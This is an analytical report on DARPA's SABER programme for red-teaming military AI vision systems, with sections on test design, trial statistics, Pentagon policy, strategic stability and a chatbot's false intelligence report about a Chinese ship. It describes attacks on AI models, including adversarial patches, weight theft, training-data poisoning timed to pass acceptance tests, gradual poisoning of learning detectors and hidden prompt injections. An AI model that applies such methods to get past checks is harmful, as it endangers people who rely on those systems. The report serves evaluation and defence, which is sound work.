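SABER has a 24-month schedule with two exercises. Contractors develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit, and a government team plans and carries out the attacks. Other teams provide systems they have already developed for military use. The models are classifiers, object detectors and similar systems, not generative AI.

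| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal camera, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Camera, possibly a thermal camera |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | From any direction |
| Red team's aim | Reduce its average speed | Make more missions fail |

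The ground vehicle is easier to ambush, because the red team can guess where it will drive and put a patch there. The drone has fewer sensors to deceive but could see the patch from any side. DARPA tells bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team must consider effects on several sensors.

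One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, another DARPA programme, and the agency neither confirmed nor corrected this in its answer. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) describes RACER's product as software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road. In an exercise at Fort Knox in October 2025, four RACER vehicles moved and detected simulated enemies on their own, but a human had to approve any shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

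Each SABER exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of one week each. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' techniques in the later ones.

### Combining the attacks

A red team that wants the vehicle to stop on a clear track might break into a computer and copy the detector's weights, then use them to compute a patch that the detector will mistake for an obstacle. The team prints the patch on matte material and lays it beside the track. If the lidar would show that the way is clear, the team must also attack the lidar electronically.

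The call for bids allows all these methods as long as the attack works through the AI. It allows hacking into the vehicle to steal the model's weights, but not taking over the steering directly.

Bastian's presentation marks eight points where an enemy could attack, including the scenery that sensors record for later training, the sensors themselves, the training database, the model and the data it receives in use. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model.

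In one example from DARPA, an intruder alters the stored training data so that the model fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. This poisoning would be especially hard to catch because the developer could run an honest acceptance test on a range and find nothing wrong. SABER will test poisoned data, but DARPA does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on the data the red team plants.

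### What the attackers know

According to the call for bids, the red team gets no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors. The FAQ adds that DARPA will vary the information it provides, from white-box access through gray-box (partial knowledge) and black-box to "hidden-box". The FAQ doesn't define "hidden-box", but it presumably means that the attacker can't even query the model.

Varying the red team's access is one of the best features of DARPA's design because it tests whether protecting the model's weights is a worthwhile defence. It is worthwhile if a patch stops the vehicle only when the red team has the weights, but secrecy won't help much if a patch computed on a surrogate model works equally well. DARPA also plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are and to measure their effect on a human supervisor's decisions.

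### Scoring the red team

DARPA scores an attack by

ARTE = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Lower values of P, T and C give a higher score.

With equal weights, a cheap patch that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5, T = C = 0.2) scores 3.3, while a slow, expensive attack that stops the vehicle completely (P = 0, T = C = 0.9) scores 1.7. That ranking may suit an army that has to disable many vehicles, but not one that has to stop a single important convoy. DARPA can change the weights to fit the situation.

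The goal is to raise the score 10, then 20, and finally 40 percent above the baseline. The red team could reach the 40 percent goal with the cheap patch by cutting T and C from 0.2 to 0.07, without slowing the vehicle any further. The score therefore measures the red team's efficiency, and a buyer of the vehicle would need to see P separately. Bastian's slides describe 1/ARTE as a proxy for security risk. This seems backwards, because 1/ARTE falls as attacks become more effective.

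### Contracts but no public results

DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but it awarded the contracts later. BAE Systems received 3.9 million dollars on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). BidPulsar lists an award of 4.7 million dollars to Lockheed Martin the same month. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth 4 million dollars to develop physical attacks. The three awards total about 12.6 million dollars.

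HigherGov (2026) lists the BAE contract as ending on 31 January 2028. If the 24 months began with that contract, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. The first two ground experiments would then have taken place by the end of August 2026.

No SABER results are public as of early October 2026, and detailed ones may never be, because much of the work is classified and DARPA must approve any publication. SABER doesn't fund better defences, although the red team will tell the system's developers what it finds.

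Even if SABER succeeds, the Pentagon would still have a lot to build. Bastian told bidders in 2025 that no US military organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that those teams had no test ground where they could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks. Cybersecurity testing, by contrast, already had an established sequence of six phases, ending with a simulated enemy attack.

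### What a sound test has to specify

A claim that a detector resists adversarial patches means little without a threat model. The testers have to state whether the attacker had the model's weights, a surrogate model or neither, and whether the attacker had access to the training data. They should report the results for each case separately, because an average across cases would depend on how often they tested each one.

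Testers have to set the perturbation budget, the limit on what an attacker can change, in physical terms. For example, it might allow two square metres of printed material per vehicle that two people can attach in ten minutes, with the drone 50 to 300 metres away in daylight. Testers also need a control, such as a random pattern of the same size, which the outdoor car tests lacked.

If a system has a defence, testers must adapt their attack to it, and a standard package such as AutoAttack is only a start. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work this adaptation can take. For each of thirteen published defences, the researchers looked for possible weak points in its paper and source code, designed a loss function that gradient descent could optimise, and used what they learned from each attempt to improve the next. A week on a test range may not be enough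 for a red team to do this unless it does much of the work beforehand.

Testing the model alone can make a system look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a patch hides an obstacle from a vehicle's camera in 80 percent of runs, but the lidar detects the obstacle in 90 percent of those runs. The vehicle then misses the obstacle in only 8 percent of runs. If the attacker can also jam the lidar, the vehicle misses it in 80 percent. Testing only the camera model would not show how much the lidar helps, and testing without jamming would not show how easily the attacker can remove that protection.

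The human supervisor is also part of the system, and that role may change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts actions and a human monitors them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Tests in which an operator approves each action wouldn't show how well an operator who only monitors would catch the same errors.

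A test result also applies only to the version tested. Developers will retrain a vehicle detector whenever the enemy changes its paint, and retraining can lower resistance to attack, as it did with Android malware detectors. Repeating the old attacks after each update takes little effort and will reveal some new weaknesses. The red team also has to compute new attacks against the updated model, because the old adversarial patches may fail even if new ones would work.

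### How many trials are enough

Suppose a red team attacks a vehicle in 60 independent trials and the vehicle never fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is 4.9 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. With one failure in 60 trials, that limit would rise to 7.7 percent.

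The testers would need 299 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 percent. In a seven-day experiment, that means about 43 trials a day, each with the vehicle, the attack and the crew in position. Simulation can supply more trials, but then the testers have to show that the simulated patches and sensors behave like real ones.

Sixty drives past one patch on a sunny afternoon share the same patch, light and place, so they are not independent trials. If the patch is badly printed, the system will pass all 60 for that reason. Independent trials need newly made patches, different places and different times of day.

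The limit applies only to the attacks and conditions in the test. If the vehicle fails only when the sun is low, and each randomly timed trial has a 3 percent chance of taking place then, there is a 16 percent chance that none of 60 trials will reveal the weakness. An enemy who discovers it can choose to attack only when the sun is low.

### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closest to requiring such tests. Its January 2023 version calls for realistic testing to show that these weapons work as intended against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. An adversarial patch or a repainted truck would count as such a countermeasure. The directive also requires further testing after changes to a system, to check that critical safety features still work. It does not set a perturbation budget, a level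 of attacker knowledge or a number of trials, so programmes could do very different amounts of adversarial testing and still comply.

In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. One of its four pillars is "assurance", meaning that systems should be reliable, robust, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The memorandum also directs agencies to adopt AI faster, which could leave less time for testing. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

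The update matters for testing partly because the directive applies only to weapons. An image classifier that supplies reports to intelligence analysts isn't a weapon, even if commanders later choose targets from those reports, so the directive may not cover it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

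## What attacks on classifiers could do to military decisions

A classifier's wrong answer causes harm only when somebody acts on it or fails to act because of it. In military use, the classifier may miss a real target or report a false one. If either happens often enough, users may stop trusting the classifier and lose the benefit of its correct answers.

### From a wrong label to a wrong decision

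A drone might search a road for military trucks and attack whatever its detector classifies as one. If a disguise hides a truck from the detector, the drone flies on and the truck delivers its load. The drone kills civilians if the detector mistakes a school bus for a truck.

The developer can trade one error for the other by changing the threshold, which is the score above which the detector reports an object. Suppose a truck scores 0.9 and a school bus 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the drone would attack both. With a threshold of 0.8, it would attack only the truck, but a disguise would have to lower the truck's score by just 0.1 instead of 0.4. Raising the threshold to protect civilians therefore makes evasion easier. Another way to protect them is to keep the low threshold and have a person check each report before an attack.

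Other classifiers select which images human analysts will examine. For example, a classifier might sort 10,000 satellite images a day, of which 20 show a mobile missile launcher. It flags 90 percent of the images with a launcher and 1 percent of the rest, and the analysts have time to examine 120 images a day. An opponent could disguise the launchers so that the classifier flags only 30 percent of the images that show them. The opponent could instead set out decoys that cause 380 more false alarms a day, so that the analysts have time to examine only about a quarter of the flagged images.

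| Situation | Images flagged | Launchers the analysts find |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 118 | 18 |
| Launchers disguised | 106 | 6 |
| Decoys added | 498 | about 4 |
| Analysts ignore the classifier and pick images at random | – | about 0.2 |

Real analysts would choose better than at random, so the last row is an exaggeration. Still, an opponent may gain more by discrediting a useful classifier than by causing it to make errors.

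Intrusion detectors classify network traffic as normal or suspicious. An intruder who evades one gains time to copy another model's weights, which can make that model easier to evade, or to alter its training images, which can poison it. False alarms can also help an attacker. If the network automatically cuts off any server that looks compromised, an attacker can fake an intrusion to shut down a supply system during an operation.

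Attackers can gradually poison detectors that keep learning, a risk that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. Suppose a detector relearns a server's normal traffic volume every week and raises an alarm when traffic is more than 20 percent above normal. An intruder who increases the traffic by 15 percent a week never sets off the alarm, but after ten weeks the server is sending four times as much data as before.

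### How an army differs from an antivirus firm

Antivirus firms also have determined opponents, and anyone can buy their products and take them apart. But a criminal who can't get past one product can look for victims who use another. A state at war has a particular enemy, so it may spend years and large sums on attacking that enemy's systems.

An adversary may also capture a drone that comes down intact. The drone may still hold its model's trained weights, and whoever extracts them can mount a white-box attack. Encrypting the model helps, but the drone has to decrypt it in flight, so the key or the decrypted model must be on board.

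Training data are scarcer for military classifiers than for most civilian ones. Photographs of ordinary trucks are easy to find, but there may be very few of an enemy's newest launcher under a camouflage net in winter. With fewer examples, a detector is more likely to fail against new disguises, and its developers depend more on public data, which an opponent may have poisoned.

Military classifiers are also likely to take longer to repair. BlackBerry Cylance fixed its antivirus product on its own servers within days of the 2019 bypass, but an army may have to update equipment that has no network connection.

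Software companies often publish the weaknesses they have fixed, but armies have good reason to hide theirs, because the enemy would learn from an admitted failure which trick worked. This secrecy can also leave an ally that uses the same detector unprepared for the same trick.

### One weakness in a thousand drones

An army that buys 1,000 drones of one type will probably run the same model on all of them. If each drone had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, an average of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 would fail, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. A commander could rely on having at least 900 working drones, because the chance of more than 100 failures is below one in 100 million.

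Now suppose the drones fail only because of one shared weakness, which has a 5 percent chance of appearing in a given operation. The average is still 50 failures, but either no drone fails or all 1,000 do, so the standard deviation is 218. Spare drones with the same model don't help, because they would fail too.

Even the 5 percent is reassuring only if the weakness appears by chance, because an enemy who has found it can wait to exploit it until the most important day of the war.

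Real fleets fall between the two cases, since a patch that fools one drone may fail against another that sees it from a different angle. An army could also split the fleet evenly between two models. If their weaknesses are independent, the chance that all the drones fail drops to 0.25 percent, while the chance that exactly half fail is 9.5 percent. But attacks often transfer between models. If the second model shares the first's weakness 60 percent of the time, the chance that all the drones fail is 3 percent. Two models trained on the same few images may therefore protect the fleet less than a second sensor would.

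One advantage of a shared model is that a single corrected version repairs every drone. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, recommends, among other things, that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass. For planners, this popular idea needs qualifying, because large numbers protect an army well against independent losses but badly against losses with a shared cause.

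### RAND Europe's five scenarios

Governments might act differently if they believed that a rival's systems, or their own, could all fail at once. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines what attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could do to strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition where no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict. The British Foreign Office commissioned both studies.

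The researchers used five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible effects. These scenarios can show how one event might lead to another, but not how often that would happen.

RAND finds that attacks on AI can undermine the credibility of British defence with both adversaries and allies, and that perceived vulnerability alone may do the same. This is plausible, because an ally who thinks Britain's drones might all fail has a reason to rely on them less, even if nobody has attacked them. An opponent might therefore get some of the benefit of an attack by bluffing.

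Another finding is that adversarial attacks may shift the advantage from defence to offence. The evidence on vehicles suggests that this depends on what the classifier is for. Fooling an enemy's air-defence classifier makes it easier for an air force to attack, but an army that paints its trucks to escape drones protects them from attack.

Evasion attacks could make a nuclear first strike less tempting. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that autonomous systems capable of striking a country's nuclear forces may threaten that country's ability to retaliate (SIPRI, 2025). Hiding missile launchers from the classifiers in such systems would help preserve that ability.

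The finding on attribution is more convincing. When an AI system fails, its owner may be unable to tell whether it malfunctioned or was attacked, or who attacked it. Suppose a radar classifier fails by itself on one day in 100, and officers put the chance of enemy interference on any day at one in 1,000. If interference always causes a failure, their estimate implies a 9 percent chance that a given failure was caused by an attack. In a crisis, they might raise their estimate of interference to one in 20, which would raise that chance to 84 percent even though the evidence from the radar is the same. They might then retaliate against a country that did nothing. In calmer times, they might dismiss a real attack as a malfunction.

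RAND adds that the spread of attack tools to non-state groups makes attribution even harder. These groups can already download attack software, but would find it harder to obtain a military model to use it on.

The last finding is that when conventional and nuclear forces share command, control and communications systems, an attack on the conventional side could accidentally hit the nuclear side and lead to escalation. Ordinary hacking could have the same result, so the risk comes more from sharing systems than from weaknesses in classifiers.

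Some of RAND's recommendations to governments deal directly with the uncertainty, such as sharing information about incidents with allies, reviewing significant attacks, preparing fallback options, and agreeing on channels for talking to adversaries. These measures would also help after an accidental failure, so they would be useful even if attacks turn out to be rare.

### Jamming, decoys and ordinary hacking

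The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI does not create a new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, however, because once NATO's operations depend on AI, interference could affect its ability to see, decide and act. The think tank also concludes that using AI offensively does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that the target, the damage and the number of casualties matter instead.

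This study also relies on judgement rather than tests. The researchers interviewed experts, developed scenarios and held a closed workshop in Washington, where participants ranked possible responses to an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. Participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes, and considered a nuclear electromagnetic pulse politically unacceptable. People may choose differently in a real attack.

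These vulnerabilities resemble older military problems but differ from ordinary software bugs. Camouflage and decoys deceived human observers long before AI existed, and stealing a model's weights is ordinary espionage. But a software company can usually fix a bug with an update, while nobody knows how to eliminate an image classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Disciplined cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply, which one of the Atlantic Council's scenarios assumes would keep the risks manageable, would not stop an adversarial patch beside a road, because the patch works without access to anyone's computer.

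A more practical objection is that an enemy has easier methods. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from military AI. They judged many of these attacks infeasible in operations, because the attacker needs too much knowledge and has no practical way to deliver the attack. They also pointed to tried methods that need no adversarial machine learning. The outdoor tests on cars fit this judgement, since the researchers had full knowledge of the detector. But the RAND study's conclusion is about hiding objects, and doesn't settle how feasible it is to create false targets or poison training data.

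The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* argues that a cyberattack on an AI system often takes less skill and money than building the system. Such an attack can still cost more than a net or an inflatable tank.

Jamming a drone's radio link works regardless of which machine-learning model the drone carries. It is less useful against a drone that can recognise its target and finish the mission without a link, which is one reason to put AI on drones. Jamming is also easier to notice than an evasion attack. The operator sees the connection drop, and the jammer's signal can reveal its position. When an evasion attack makes the detector miss a truck, the road looks empty to the operator.

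An adversarial attack is therefore most attractive when the drone no longer needs its link or when the victim must not notice the attack. For most other purposes, the cheaper methods seem the better choice today, and DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operations supports this. RAND Europe's warning about misread failures applies whatever an attack costs, as long as officers think one is possible.

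### Systems that mix open and secret data

Few commanders see a classifier's answer by itself. They increasingly use decision-support systems, which combine data from many sources and help users choose targets or other actions. The US military used one of these, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was using "every tool of AI" in that war, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Neither statement means that software chose the targets. A writer who published a book about Maven told the Carnegie Endowment that every US combatant command has the system, and that the original idea was a map on which a user could click a white dot and get its coordinates for a strike.

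A dot on a map doesn't show how the system identified the target. Suppose two independent reports are each wrong 10 percent of the time. The chance that both are wrong is 1 percent, so a commander can reasonably trust a target that appears in both. But if the second report repeats a classifier's output from the first, the chance that both are wrong is still 10 percent, and one successful evasion attack makes the reports appear to confirm each other.

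These systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armies to add commercial and public information to their own. Opponents can easily publish a false shipping record or a doctored photograph, though they would find it hard to insert a message into secret signals intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tries to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited websites associated with the network. An attacker can also hide instructions to a language model in a document the model will read, and neither method requires access to the model.

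Such forgeries can do damage even if they deceive nobody. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, has warned that generated voices, faces and documents could cast doubt on any data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Американские военные больше не знают, чему верить*. He also credited analytical AI models with helping to rescue the pilot of a downed F-15 in April. An army that stopped trusting its data would lose that kind of help.

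### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and open information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

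CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that had supplied the underlying intelligence responded to CNN's questions.

This was an error rather than an attack, as nothing in the accounts suggests that an opponent planted the information. The system was also a chatbot that writes text, not a classifier trained on labelled examples. The case is still relevant because a false target passed from one analyst to an armed boarding party with little to stop it, and a false answer caused by an enemy could have taken the same route.

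### When human review helps

Somebody prevented the boarding by going back to the underlying intelligence. Other people had read the document earlier, but it looked like any other intelligence report and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A reviewer needs to know that AI produced a claim, see the evidence behind it, and have the time and authority to stop the operation. A ship moves slowly enough to allow this, but an operator approving a drone strike on a moving truck may have only seconds.

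Pressure for speed makes careful checking harder. CNN's sources said that analysts were under pressure from AI to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. SIPRI warns that a recommendation whose reasoning is hidden can bias a decision-maker towards acting. The Atlantic Council considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, partly because they may lose skills as they delegate more work to machines.

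Requiring human approval does not solve these problems by itself. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one source familiar with US military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. Officials also said there was no single standard for checking information from AI.

People can also spot an error without getting it corrected. A US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had noted years earlier that the former naval building was now a school. But the analyst had entered the warning in a software tool with no link to the main target database. This too was a data-handling failure, not an attack on a classifier. Human review could have helped only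 if the correction had reached the people planning the strike.

A human reviewer can do more against an attack that deceives only the classifier than against one that also deceives people. A reviewer who would immediately recognise a striped truck may still be deceived by a good decoy, or by a forged manifest if there is no independent record to compare it with.

The analysts searching for missile launchers could check a random sample of the unflagged images to catch launchers that the classifier has missed. When disguises hide 14 of the day's 20 launchers, checking 200 unflagged images a day would reveal a missed launcher every three or four days, compared with one every 25 days without disguises. The analysts would see from this increase that something had changed, but they would have to examine more than twice as many images as they have time for now.
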